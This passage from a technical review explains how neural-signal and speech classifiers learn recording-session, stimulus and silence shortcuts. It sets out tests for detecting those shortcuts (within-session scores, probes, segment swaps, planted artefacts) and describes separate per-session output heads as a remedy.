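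Most patients in these data contributed a single ECG, so the mixed folds were already close to a subject-wise split, but they still overestimated performance at a new hospital. A network identified the source of an ECG with 96.9% accuracy, compared with 42.4% for always choosing the largest source, so the ECGs contained information that a classifier could use as a shortcut. But hospitals also differ in their patients and in how doctors assign diagnoses, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from those of a shortcut. Leinonen and colleagues still consider ordinary cross-validation with mixed folds suitable when several hospitals develop a classifier together for their own use.

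### New people, same videos

Li and colleagues argue in their survey of cross-subject EEG decoding that when each person goes through several classes, "the identity shortcut is not available", because knowing who someone is does not reveal their state. This fits the small losses that Wang and colleagues found, but it is strictly true only if each class is equally common in every person. If sessions A and B of the toy data were two people, each would have both labels, but identity would still predict the label with 80% accuracy.

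Even with balanced classes, a network can learn to recognise the stimulus instead of its category, much as it can learn to recognise the subject instead of the disease. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* examines a dataset in which ten people viewed 72 pictures from six categories, each picture 72 times. Later studies trained networks on it to recognise the category. A random split puts responses to the same picture into both the training and test sets, so a network can learn the 72 pictures and which category each belongs to. The paper tests each trained model on responses to pictures it had trained on and on responses to new pictures. The usual procedure had overestimated accuracy by 4.46 to 7.42%, depending on the model, and the most accurate models were the most overestimated. The paper proposes holding out one picture from every category at a time.

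In emotion research, people typically watch film clips. Some data sets take the label from the clip, so everyone who watches a sad clip is labelled "sad", whatever they felt. Xu and Plataniotis (2026) point out in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* that a network can then predict the label by recognising the clip. A subject-wise split does not reveal this, because the held-out subjects watched the same clips as the training subjects.

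They examined three published methods, CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST. Each method first trains an encoder, a set of shared layers, to produce similar features for different people's responses to the same clip. It then trains an output head to predict the emotion. The data came from FACED, in which 123 people watched 28 clips, and SEED, in which 15 people watched 15 clips in each of three sessions. The researchers held out some people and some clips together and retrained the head on the rest.

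#### The matched baseline

Comparing this joint score with an ordinary subject-wise score would be unfair, because holding out clips also leaves fewer to train on, which could lower accuracy even if the head had learned nothing about individual clips. Xu and Plataniotis therefore use a *matched baseline*, in which they train the head on the same reduced set of clips and test it on the same new people, but with clips from the training set. The two scores then differ only in whether the head had trained on the test clips.

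#### The permutation correction

The test procedure can create a difference between the scores. All three methods, as released, use the training epoch (one pass through the training data) that scores highest on the test fold. Selecting the epoch this way inflates the score by chance, and the inflation is larger when the fold is small, as it is when both people and clips are held out.

To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the training labels across combinations of person and clip, so that neither the clip nor its emotion predicted the label any more. An unbiased procedure would then score 50% on both tests of a two-class problem. These are the balanced accuracies, in percent, for telling positive from negative clips in FACED:

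| Method | Labels | Known clips | New clips | Drop | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | Real | 71.72 | 60.21 | 11.51 | 17.90 |
| CLISA | Shuffled | 55.33 | 61.71 | −6.39 | |
| MSHCL | Real | 76.42 | 74.02 | 2.40 | 5.35 |
| MSHCL | Shuffled | 55.43 | 58.37 | −2.94 | |
| DAEST | Real | 81.76 | 61.01 | 20.75 | 26.12 |
| DAEST | Shuffled | 54.73 | 60.10 | −5.37 | |

With shuffled labels, CLISA scored 6.39 points higher on new clips than on known ones. The procedure had therefore understated the real drop, and adding 6.39 to the measured 11.51 gives a corrected drop of 17.90 points. Across all methods and data sets, the corrected drops ranged from 2.17 to 44.43 points.

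The correction assumes that choosing the best epoch helps equally with real and with shuffled labels. This may not be true, and for MSHCL the correction accounts for more than half of the final figure. Choosing the epoch on separate validation data would avoid the problem. But the drops in this table are positive even without the correction.

In the same table, CLISA did slightly worse on new clips with real labels than with shuffled ones, and DAEST did less than one point better. For these two methods, the test gives almost no evidence that the head learned anything about emotion that applied to new clips. MSHCL still did nearly 16 points better with real labels.

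#### How much of the drop is memorisation?

Xu and Plataniotis describe their figures as a lower bound because they held clips out only when training the head, after the encoder had already trained on all of them.

Part of a drop could also come from differences in how people respond to the clips, since two sad clips may not produce the same response. A head that had learned a real but incomplete pattern of sadness from a few clips would then do worse on a new one. To show that the encoders hold information about individual clips, the researchers sorted the clips into arbitrary groups, each with one clip from every emotion, and trained heads to predict the group. On new people, these heads did 6 to 47 points better with known clips than with new ones. Recognising clips would therefore work on a new person, but the test does not measure how much the emotion heads relied on it.

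The largest drop, DAEST's 44 points, comes from the nine-emotion version of FACED and deserves some caution. Each test fold covered only three emotions, the same three that had lost training clips. That imbalance alone may have biased the head towards the other six.

Data sets in which people report their own feelings are a useful comparison because the clip does not fully determine the label. Xu and Plataniotis recommend reporting results both on these and on data sets where it does. Holding out clips is still sensible with self-reported labels, since a clip that makes most viewers sad would predict most of their answers.

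### Scoring within sessions

The splits so far change which data the classifier is tested on. A within-session score can be added to any split, and it changes how the predictions are compared.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for every sample from session A of the toy data and 0 for every sample from session B. The pooled AUROC compares each of the 100 positives with each of the 100 negatives, which makes 10,000 pairs:

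- In 6,400 pairs the positive comes from A and the negative from B, and the classifier ranks them correctly.
- In 400 pairs the positive comes from B and the negative from A, and it ranks them wrongly.
- In 3,200 pairs both come from the same session, so they tie and count as half.

The pooled AUROC is (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80. The within-session AUROC uses only pairs from the same session. These are all ties, so it is 0.50 in both A and B.

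The signal from the logistic regression example makes the comparison more informative:

| What the classifier uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-session AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Session only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Signal only | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Both, with the best weights | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The classifier that uses no information about the target has a higher pooled AUROC than the one that uses only the target. The within-session score ranks them correctly. It also shows that adding the session to the signal does not help distinguish positives from negatives recorded under the same conditions.

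Within-session balanced accuracy is still worth reporting. The classifier that uses both features has a within-session AUROC of 0.64, but its balanced accuracy in each session is about 50% because the session almost always determines its decisions. Setting a separate threshold for each session would recover some of the lost accuracy, but this requires some labelled data or an assumption about how common positives are.

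Holding out a whole session has a similar effect. A logistic regression trained only on A can't learn a difference between sessions, but it learns that positives are common. On B it would label nearly everything positive and be right about 20% of the time, although its AUROC there would be 0.64. A change in label rates can therefore push accuracy on a new session far below chance even when the classifier has learned the right signal.

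A within-session score needs both labels in each session, so it does not work for individual patients in a disease study. There the comparison has to be made within a larger group, such as patients and controls recorded at the same site with the same device. Sessions with few samples of one label give noisy scores, and recording one condition per block can inflate the score, as in the image experiments. The score also does not replace a group-wise split, because a network can still gain from memorising neighbouring samples if the test sessions are also in the training set.

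### What a split leaves in place

Changing the test set does not change what the network learns from the training set. Xu and colleagues showed this with recordings from watermelons and from people listening to speech. They tested on subjects absent from training and split the remaining data into training and validation sets in two ways. When they split it by sample, accuracy was very high in training and validation but at chance on the test subjects. When they split it by subject, training accuracy was still high, but validation accuracy was at chance too. The network had learned to recognise the stretches of recording in both cases, but splitting by subject revealed this during validation, before the final test.

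A split can influence a network indirectly, through the settings and training length researchers choose with it. If the validation set is segment-wise, they will tend to choose ones that favour memorisation, even if the final test is subject-wise. The validation set should therefore hold out the same kind of group as the test set. Leinonen and colleagues suggest leave-source-out validation for choosing features and settings that carry over to new hospitals, though a nested version that also provides the final score needs much more computation. This validation can only select the best of the networks tried, and all of them may rely on the session.

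A group-wise split also misses any artefact that the training and test groups share. If a clinic records 40 patients on one amplifier and 40 healthy controls on another, a network that detects the amplifier scores 100% under leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, because the amplifier predicts the held-out person's diagnosis as well as it did those in the training set.

Testing on data from a second clinic would reveal that a network relies on the amplifier if that clinic used other equipment or recorded both groups on the same machine. However, a network can still pass this source-wise test by relying on a difference that both clinics share. For example, if both record patients in a ward and controls in a laboratory, the network could distinguish the groups by room noise. Detecting this requires either recordings that break the pattern or tests on the network itself, such as adding ward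 noise to the recordings of healthy controls and checking whether its predictions change.

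## Testing whether a trained classifier uses the session

A network's features can contain information about the session that its predictions do not depend on. Information is *encoded* if it can be recovered from the features, and *used* if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the prediction.

In the logistic regression on the toy data, one of the two inputs is the session, so the inputs identify the session perfectly whatever the weights are. The classifier uses the session only if the session's weight is not zero. With a weight of 1.39, moving a sample with a signal of zero from session A to session B lowers its predicted probability of being positive from 80% to 20%, while with a weight of zero the probability stays the same.

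### Encoded but not used

*Neural Data Needs Semantic Tokenization* (Bae and Cha, 2026) compared six networks, some trained and some with random weights, on recordings from mice doing a visual task. Each session recorded different neurons, and none of the networks had trained on the 53 sessions used for the comparison. Bae and Cha measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify the session from each network's features. They also fitted a decoder on five other sessions and measured how well it predicted whether the mouse moved. The two scores were almost uncorrelated across the networks, with a rank correlation of −0.09, or 0.03 with reaction time in place of movement.

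The decoder's score did correlate (0.94) with a different property, the similarity across sessions of the direction in feature space that separates movement from no movement. But six networks are too few to settle the matter. The correlation measured at −0.09 could plausibly have a true value anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.8.

Deleting session information from a network's features is a more direct test. Bae and Cha took one trained network and removed from its features the three directions that best separated the sessions. The movement score, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.564 to 0.546, and the share of variance explained in reaction time fell from 0.401 to 0.252. Recognising a new session would not have helped the decoder, so the reaction-time loss is not a sign of a shortcut, and the deleted directions must also have carried real information about reaction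 time.

The deletion was probably also incomplete. In a related test, removing the main session directions did not make the session harder to identify, because information about it was spread across all the features. So movement decoding did not depend much on the three deleted directions, but it may still have depended on other session information.

Some definitions of a shortcut do not separate encoding from use. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) study detectors of computer-generated speech. For a cue to count as a shortcut, they require that it correlate with the label in the training data and that the network's features encode it. A network could meet both conditions even if its output layer ignored the cue. Their experiments do test for use, by altering the cue in test recordings and measuring how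 much the errors increase.

### Probing for the session

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a frozen network's features to see what information they contain. To test for session information, a researcher trains the probe to predict which session each sample came from. The researcher takes the same precautions as when checking the data, using test samples from different times than the training samples and running the probe separately for each label.

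*Breaking Shortcut Learning for Cross-Trial EEG-Guided Target Speech Extraction* (Shin, Choi and Lee, 2026) combined a probe with two further tests to examine NeuroHeed. This network receives a mixture of two voices together with the listener's EEG and is trained to output the voice the listener is attending to. The study used the KUL dataset, in which 16 people each completed eight trials of about six minutes. Listeners attended to the same speaker throughout a trial, so each trial is a block. Every mixture was used in two trials, with a different voice attended in each, so the audio alone does not show which voice was attended.

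The researchers first trained NeuroHeed on part of every trial. A linear probe on its EEG features then correctly identified the trial for 55.4% to 75.7% of the held-out segments, depending on the trial, compared with 12.5% by chance. Recognising the attended speaker could not explain this result, because there were only three speakers and a probe using only speaker identity could be right in at most three trials out of eight, or 37.5%.

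A high probe score means that the session is easy to read from the features, but not that training put that information there. In the mouse data, a probe (a simple classifier) correctly identified the session for 34.7% of trials from the features of one untrained network and 40.6% after training, compared with 1.9% for guessing. A probe's score on a trained network should therefore be compared with its score on an untrained copy of the same network.

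A low score is weak evidence as well. A linear probe can miss information that a more complex output head would find.

### Swapping segments within a session

This test replaces an input with data from another moment of the same session, so the signal no longer matches the moment. Shin and colleagues left the trained network and the audio unchanged and replaced each EEG segment in the test set with one recorded at least 30 seconds away in the same trial.

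An output counts as correct if it is closer to the attended voice than to the ignored one. Accuracy was 86.9% with the matching EEG and 86.6% with the swapped EEG, and the quality of the extracted speech barely changed either. The network was therefore not following the brain's response to the words as the listener heard them, which such a system is supposed to do.

An unchanged score could also mean that the network does not use the swapped input. That is unlikely here, since the network would score near 50% with the audio alone.

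A more serious problem is that the target may produce a lasting signal. Someone who attends to one speaker for six minutes is probably in a similar state 30 seconds later, so a network that had learned a genuine, slowly changing trace of attention would perform just as well after the swap. The test is useless for disease detection, because a patient with Parkinson's disease has it in every segment.

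The swap works best for networks with two inputs that have to match. If the classifier has only one input, swapping a positive sample for a negative one from the same session and comparing the outputs amounts to computing a within-session score.

### Retraining on mismatched data

A researcher can also break the link between signal and target in the training data, leave the session structure intact, and retrain the network. If the retrained network scores as well as the original, session structure alone is enough to produce that score.

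Shin and colleagues paired the audio of each trial with EEG from a different trial, retrained NeuroHeed on these mismatched pairs, and used the same pairs for validation and testing. The EEG no longer contained valid information about the voices in the mixture, but each trial's EEG was still paired with one fixed answer. Accuracy was 86.8%, practically the same as with the correct pairs. The equivalent test for a classifier with one input is to shuffle the diagnoses among subjects, as Wang and colleagues did.

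One weakness of this test is that it examines a retrained network instead of the original. A network trained on the correct pairs might have reached 87% by following attention, even though session structure would have been enough. The swap test makes this unlikely for NeuroHeed because that test used the original network.

A partial fall in accuracy is difficult to interpret, because when two cues lead to the same answer, a network can rely on either. If accuracy had dropped from 87% to 70%, the 17-point drop would not measure how much the original network relied on the signal.

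On trials absent from training, NeuroHeed's accuracy averaged 37.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. But the standard deviation over eight runs was 36 points, so the average has a standard error of about 13 points and is compatible with chance. Such a large spread would be expected if the network matches each new trial to the most similar training trial and then gets nearly all of the new trial right or nearly all of it wrong.

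The way the researchers split the trials may also have lowered the average. For each test trial, the validation trial used the same mixture, but the listener attended to the other voice. A version of the network that did well in validation by consistently selecting one voice would then do badly in the test. On a second data set, DTU, the average was 55.8%.

Shin and colleagues repeated both mismatch tests on a network they had trained differently to avoid the shortcut. Its accuracy on KUL fell from 62.3% to 45.0% with swapped EEG and to 48.7% after mismatched training. On DTU it fell from 70.4% to about 50% in both tests. Accuracy should fall like this if a network needs the right EEG at the right moment. The comparison with NeuroHeed is not quite fair, however, because these scores come from unseen trials, where recognising the trial would not have helped any network. The probe gives a better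 comparison, and its accuracy at identifying the trial from the new network's features was only about chance level.

### Input without the target

Some parts of a recording, such as the silence before someone speaks or the EEG before a picture appears, should contain no trace of the target. Researchers can train a classifier on these parts alone to test whether they predict the label. To test whether an existing network uses them, researchers can remove or alter them in its test data.

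#### Silence in fake speech

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, did both with ASVspoof 2019, then the most established data set for telling real speech from computer-generated speech. The real recordings had longer silences at the beginning and end. Text-to-speech systems usually produce none, partly because developers trim silence from the training data.

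A small network given only the length of the opening silence had an equal error rate of 15.1%. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where a detector accepts fakes at the same rate as it rejects real recordings, and guessing gives 50%. The researchers then trained a larger network on complete recordings. When they removed the silence from only the test data, the larger network's error rose from 7.35% to 35.32%.

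Part of that rise may come from unfamiliar input rather than a missing cue. The same kind of network had an error of 27.28% when the researchers also trimmed the silence from the training data. This suggests that about 8 of the 28 points came from the mismatch between training and test data, and about 20 from the loss of the silence.

Even those 20 points may not all come from a shortcut. Müller and colleagues point out that silence in a real recording contains faint background noise that a speech synthesiser may not imitate perfectly, so a detector can legitimately use that noise. They object to the uneven *length* of the silences. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) masked parts of the recordings to separate the effect of the amount of silence from that of its content. The proportion of silence mattered for detecting text-to-speech, while the content of the silence mattered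 for detecting voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's.

Later work found the same cue in other datasets. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) describes an opening silence in the fake audio of FakeAVCeleb, a collection of manipulated videos, and reports that supervised detectors rely on it. Rubio and colleagues note that the makers of ASVspoof 5, a later edition of the speech benchmark, trimmed the silence and evened out the loudness in its evaluation data but left both differences in the training data. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) combines several specialised components in one detector, including one that receives only the lengths of silences. When this component gives strong evidence and the others do not, as with one of the speech synthesisers, the benchmark result probably reflects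 the shortcut.

Modern pretrained networks have the same problem. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained a small classifier on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a large speech network, with its weights fixed. Trimming silence from only the test recordings raised the equal error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. They trained and tested with and without silence in all four combinations, which helps to separate the effect of losing the cue from the effect of unfamiliar input. Stricter trimming can also remove quiet speech, which changes the signal the classifier is meant to use.

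Adding silence can be just as misleading as removing it. WavLM's first layer normalises each recording over its whole length, so zeros added at the end change the features of the speech itself. Elabid and Arar measured an average change of 31% in the fourth layer's features for untrimmed recordings. Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of zeros or noise to the beginning or end of fake recordings, which multiplied one detector's error score by 45 to 67. The ratio looks dramatic because the score on the original recordings was only 0.004. The detector also takes in only about four seconds of sound, so padding at the beginning would have pushed out almost all the speech if the researchers added it before cutting recordings to length.

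#### Silence in clinical speech

The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection of speech for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* that its silences were enough for a nearly perfect diagnosis. They extracted the pauses from each recording, joined them and trained a speech network on the result. They did the same with other data sets for comparison.

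| Recordings | Accuracy, full recording | Accuracy, silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt corpus | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt corpus, noise reduced and volume normalised | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin speakers, same task | 81.0% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS (cleaned Pitt recordings) | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo (cleaned Pitt recordings) | 77.7% | 61.3% |

The comparisons make this result much stronger than the 98.9% alone. Silence was barely informative in the Mandarin recordings, although the task was the same. Cleaning the Pitt recordings removed most of the information in their silence, and accuracy on the full recordings was then 82%, similar to that on the other data sets.

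Liu and colleagues also trained a network on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers'. It identified the participant's diagnosis with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin data. The interviewer's speech could itself reflect the diagnosis, though, since people may speak differently to someone who is visibly confused. It is also unclear from the paper whether the network had trained on other parts of the same recordings. If it had, it could have recognised individual recordings instead of a difference between the two groups.

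Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, extended the test to five more collections. They compared classifiers that received whole recordings, only the first second, or only the parts without speech. In most of the collections, the first second is usually silence, set-up noise or the experimenter. Silence alone often did as well as the full recording, but the individual results deserve very different amounts of trust:

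- **Parkinson's disease (NeuroVoz, 112 speakers).** With one set of acoustic features, F1 was 0.71 for silence and 0.72 for full recordings. Noise reduction lowered the silence score to 0.54. This is good evidence of a recording cue, even though the makers describe the same room and equipment for everyone.
- **Depression (DAIC-WoZ, 275 speakers).** The same features gave 0.67 for silence and 0.66 for full recordings. But about three quarters of the speakers were not depressed, and always answering "not depressed" would also give a weighted F1 of about 0.66. Silence matched speech here because neither classifier had learned much.
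- **Slurred speech (TORGO, 15 speakers).** Silence scored up to 0.90 on the original recordings. One fifth of the speakers is three people, so this could easily be luck. The disorder can also affect breathing, which may be audible between words.
- **Stuttering (UCLASS, 128 speakers).** This collection has no healthy speakers, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted the place of recording instead. Silence gave 0.89, compared with 0.85 for full recordings.

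The stuttering result confirms that silence can reveal the recording site, but it does not show whether a diagnostic classifier would use that information. Jouaiti and Ma say that their results do not identify the source of the cues or show that all the performance comes from confounding.

#### Before the stimulus

The EEG equivalent of silence is the second before a stimulus. If pictures appear in random order and a classifier can predict the next one from that second, it must be using something other than the response to the picture. In a block design the result is ambiguous, because people know what is coming and may prepare for it. Filtering can also spread the response backwards in time, so the test needs data filtered in a way that prevents this. EEG recorded from watermelons avoids both problems, but it tests a recording system and a type of network, not a classifier already trained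 on people.

### Explaining what the network responds to

The tests so far require a guess about what the shortcut might be. Explanation methods can help when nobody has a guess. *Attribution* methods score each part of an input by how much it affects the prediction, and concept methods look for a common theme across many inputs.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, checked such a method against known cues. They built training sets in which every clip of one sound also contained a second sound, such as laughter in every clip of applause. They also built matching sets without the second sound for comparison.

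The method masks 0.1-second pieces of a clip and measures how the network's output changes. It keeps the 10% of the clip that affects the output most, and six audio-language models describe it. A language model then identifies descriptions that recur across 30 clips, and a concept counts if it appears in the descriptions from at least three of the six models.

The researchers checked separately whether each network had learned the shortcut, by testing it on clips with and without the second sound. The drops below are differences in balanced accuracy between these two kinds of clip:

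| Target and second sound | Drop, trained with second sound | Drop, trained without it | Second sound named as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.075 | −0.098 | "Laughter" |
| Bird and wind | 0.176 | 0.083 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car and male speech | 0.130 | 0.006 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.268 | 0.000 | "Speaking" |
| Dog and clock | −0.006 | −0.035 | Not named |

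The drop was statistically significant for every pair except dog and clock, so Bolaños and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned four shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of them but described the fourth, wind, only vaguely. It correctly did not report a clock shortcut.

The clips with and without wind were different recordings, and the column for networks trained without the second sound shows that the windy ones were easier even when there was no wind shortcut to learn. Nearly half of the drop for birds may therefore come from the choice of clips. For applause, the same comparison suggests a stronger shortcut than the 0.075 does.

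The method can only find concepts that its language models can recognise. These models described some applause as an explosion and a small dog as sneezing. Electrode drift or a slightly different amplifier gain would be much harder to find this way because neither has an everyday name. Someone also has to decide whether a concept is legitimate. For example, the network trained on applause without laughter responded to "Crowd Noise", which may just happen to be in the clips or may be part of what applause sounds like.

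A useful way to check an explanation is to remove the feature it identifies. For TORGO, Jouaiti and Ma found that their classifier was influenced most by loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. When they gave all recordings the same loudness, the classifier relied on other features instead, and the score on silence alone was still 0.92. The explanation had correctly identified one of several cues that the classifier could use.

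#### Muting features

A researcher can also leave the input unchanged and switch off features inside the network to see how the predictions change. This is difficult when a single unit responds to both the target and the shortcut. A *sparse autoencoder* can help. This small network learns to represent the features with a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time, and to reconstruct the original features from them. Ideally, each new unit responds to only one thing.

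In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) removed shortcut features from image classifiers without retraining them. In one data set of skin tumours, half the training images of benign tumours showed a coloured bandage, compared with 0.5% of the malignant ones. A standard image network recognised only 33.5% of the malignant tumours that had a bandage. The researchers then set to zero the 1% of autoencoder units most correlated with bandages. This raised the figure to 74.9%, and raised average accuracy over the four combinations of tumour type and bandage from 71.6% to 83.0%. The classifier had therefore used the bandages as well as encoding them.

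Muting worked less well for an older network on pictures of birds. Accuracy on its worst group rose from 20.2% to at most about 51%, and retraining the last layer worked better. A shortcut spread over many units, like the session information in the mouse data, is probably harder to mute.

The method needs examples labelled for the shortcut. Recordings usually have these labels already, since the session of every sample is normally known. But if the session predicts the label, the units that respond most to the session may include some that respond to the target. Muting them would then lower accuracy even in a network without a shortcut. Choosing the units from samples with a single label avoids this, and Ahsan and colleagues got almost the same result for the tumours when they used only benign examples. Muting the same number of random units provides a useful comparison. Bae and Cha did this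 with random directions instead of units and found no effect.

### Planting a known artefact

A negative result means little if the test could not have found a shortcut. A *positive control* checks this by giving the network a shortcut on purpose. For EEG, the steps might look like this:

1. Add a 50 Hz hum of fixed strength to 80% of the positive training samples and 20% of the negative ones. The hum alone then predicts the label with 80% accuracy, like the session in the toy data.
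2. Train the network and test it on data in which the hum goes with the opposite label. If accuracy does not fall, the network has not learned the shortcut, and there is nothing to detect.
3. Run the tests. A negative result from a test that misses the hum is worth little.
4. Repeat with weaker hums to find the smallest one that each test can detect.

Step 2 is necessary because networks do not learn every available cue, as the dog and clock pair showed.

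Abu Ayoub and colleagues mixed target sounds with quieter backgrounds, and their method can be used to set the strength of a planted sound. They measured the perceived loudness of both sounds before setting the background 8 decibels below the target. Listeners checked the mixtures, and the researchers discarded those in which the background drowned out the target, could not be heard or contained unintended sounds. Without such checks, a planted cue can hide the target, and the resulting fall in accuracy would not be due to a shortcut.

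The control is more informative with a second network, trained on data in which the hum appears in half of the samples of each label. The hum is then just as easy to detect but does not help predict the label. A probe should find the hum in both networks, but a test for use should give a much stronger result in the first. A test that gives equally strong results in both is measuring whether the networks encode the hum, or just how much the hum damages the signal.

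The planted artefact should resemble the one the researcher is worried about. A test that detects a steady hum may still miss a slow drift across 64 electrodes. A more realistic control would be to take drift from a recording made without a task and add it to the real data at a chosen strength.

### An order of tests by cost

The cheapest tests need only the trained network's predictions, so it makes sense to start with them:

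1. **Swap segments, or alter the parts without the target.** Each version takes one pass through the test data.
2. **Probe the features.** This takes one more pass and a small classifier, and the same again for an untrained copy.
3. **Train a classifier on silence or pre-stimulus data.** A simple classifier is often enough, and this can be done before the main network exists.
4. **Compute explanations or mute features.** Masking requires many passes for each sample, and somebody has to inspect the results. Muting requires training an autoencoder.
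5. **Retrain on mismatched data.** This costs at least one full training run, and several are better because runs vary.
6. **Plant an artefact.** This costs a full training run for each strength, after which the other tests have to be repeated.

Testing can often stop early. If swapping the EEG leaves accuracy unchanged in a task where the signal should vary from second to second, more tests will add little, and working on the data or the training method is a better use of time. If all the easier tests are negative, planting an artefact is worth the extra work, because it shows whether those tests could have detected a shortcut.

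## Separate output heads on shared layers

If a network relies on which session a recording came from, one remedy is to supply that information directly. Each session gets its own output head on top of shared layers, and the head's intercept stores how common positives were in that session. Recognising the session from the signal then no longer lowers the training loss.

The design comes from multitask learning, which Rich Caruana described in a 1997 paper. One network learns several related tasks at once and shares most of its layers between them, so what it learns for one task can help with the others. Here the tasks are detecting the target in session A and detecting it in session B.

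### The network and its training

For a sample x, the shared layers produce a list of features, h(x). The head of session g has one weight per feature, w_g, and an intercept, b_g. It computes a score and turns it into p, the probability that the sample is positive:

score = w_g · h(x) + b_g

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of samples from several sessions, keeping the session name with each sample.
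2. Pass the whole batch through the shared layers.
3. Send each sample's features to the head of its own session.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss, average it within each session, and then average over sessions, so that a long recording does not outweigh a short one.
5. Update the weights. Each head changes only because of its own session's samples, while the shared layers change because of all of them.

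Starting each intercept at ln(positives / negatives) helps, because if the intercepts start at zero, the first training steps still favour features that identify the session. In the toy data, this starting value is 1.386 for session A and −1.386 for session B.

### Why recognising the session stops paying

Code positive labels as y = 1 and negative ones as y = 0. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to a sample's score is p − y, the sample's error. Raising b_g raises every score in session g by the same amount, so the slope with respect to b_g is the sum of the session's errors. At the best intercept this slope is zero:

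sum over session g of (p − y) = 0

Some features, such as a trace of the amplifier's gain, have the same value, c_g, for every sample in session g. The gradient of such a feature's weight is c_g times the sum of the errors. That sum is zero, so the gradient is too.

The same holds for the shared layers that would produce such a feature. If a small change in one of their weights shifts the features of all samples in a session equally, it also shifts all the session's scores equally, as a change in the intercept would. When the intercept is already at its best value, such a small shift leaves the loss unchanged. In practice, most weight changes shift some samples more than others. Only these differences between samples of the same session affect the loss, and they lower it only if they match the remaining errors.

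In the toy data, the session feature is +1 in A and −1 in B. A pooled head gives every sample p = 0.5 at the start of training.

| | Sum of errors, A | Sum of errors, B | Gradient of the session feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled head | 50 − 80 = −30 | 50 − 20 = +30 | −30 − 30 = −60 |
| Intercepts of +1.386 and −1.386 | 80 − 80 = 0 | 20 − 20 = 0 | 0 |

Dividing −60 by the 200 samples gives −0.30, the slope of the loss. The logistic regression example gave +0.30 because it reported the push on the weight, which has the opposite sign to the slope.

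However, the heads do not strengthen the signal. With the intercepts in place, the signal's gradient has a magnitude of 0.08, the same as after the pooled classifier had fitted the session. Logistic regression also reaches the same session offset (1.386) and signal weight (0.5) with or without separate heads, so the two classifiers make identical predictions on sessions A and B.

In the pooled classifier, the session's contribution is a response to the input, so it also affects predictions for any new recording that resembles A. With separate intercepts, the contribution is a pair of constants that a researcher can replace. Suppose a new session comes from A's amplifier and has equal numbers of positives and negatives. The pooled classifier labels nearly everything positive and is right about half the time. A classifier that uses the signal weight with an intercept of zero is right 60% of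 the time.

Despite this derivation, the shared layers may still encode the session, for two reasons. The first is weight decay, a common penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. If it adds (λ/2) × b_g² to the summed loss, the errors in session g sum to −λb_g instead of zero. With λ = 10, the intercept of session A stops at about 0.90, the session's errors sum to −9, and the session feature regains a gradient of −18. Exempting the intercepts from the penalty prevents this. The second is the starting weights. Shared layers that already encode the session, because of earlier pooled training or by chance, may go on encoding it, since a zero gradient does not remove it. A probe can then find the session even when the predictions no longer require it.

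Giving the rarer label more weight within each session also brings the error sums to zero at the start of training, without extra heads. It keeps the signal's gradient at 0.125 instead of 0.08. But here too, a few odd recordings can have a large effect.

### What separate heads do not fix

#### High accuracy with nothing learned

If every head weight is zero and only the intercepts remain, the network follows the session rule and classifies 80% of the samples correctly. Its cross-entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.500 per sample, although it has not used the signal. A falling loss or high accuracy on held-out samples from the same sessions is therefore not evidence that the network has learned the signal, and only a within-session score can provide that evidence.

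#### One-class sessions

If a session contains only positives, every error p − 1 is negative, and no finite intercept makes the errors sum to zero. The intercept keeps growing, as the session's weight does in the pooled classifier. Because the intercept can fit the labels by itself, the gradients that reach the shared layers shrink toward zero. In a disease study with one head per patient, the shared layers would learn nothing lasting about the disease.

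Each group that gets its own head must therefore contain both labels. In a disease study, a group could be all the recordings from one clinic, device or period, as long as they include both patients and healthy controls. If no such group exists, separate heads cannot help.

Unequal sessions lie in between. Once the intercept fits, the gradient that a session contributes to the signal is proportional to

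(positives × negatives) / (positives + negatives)

This is 16 for each toy session, compared with 25 for a balanced session of the same size. For the KR10 robot arm, the five one-class sessions contribute zero and the two mixed ones contribute about 18 and 37. The shared layers therefore learn roughly as much about faults from all 1,427 runs as they would from 220 runs in balanced sessions.

One-class sessions push the session signature into the shared layers until their intercepts have grown, so it is simpler to leave them out of this stage of training.

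#### Artefacts that follow the label inside a session

The derivation covers only what is constant within a session. Suppose the laboratory recorded the positives of session A with a lamp on and the negatives with it off, and did the reverse in session B. The lamp's hum is coded as +1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off. With the intercepts already fitted, the gradient with respect to the hum's weight is −32 in A and +32 in B.

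In a shared head, the two gradients cancel and the weight on the hum stays at zero. In separate heads, each gradient acts on its own weight, so A's head learns to predict "positive" from the hum and B's head learns to predict "negative". Both heads also train the shared layers to extract the hum. The within-session score is 100%, and the failure appears only in a session with a different pattern of lighting.

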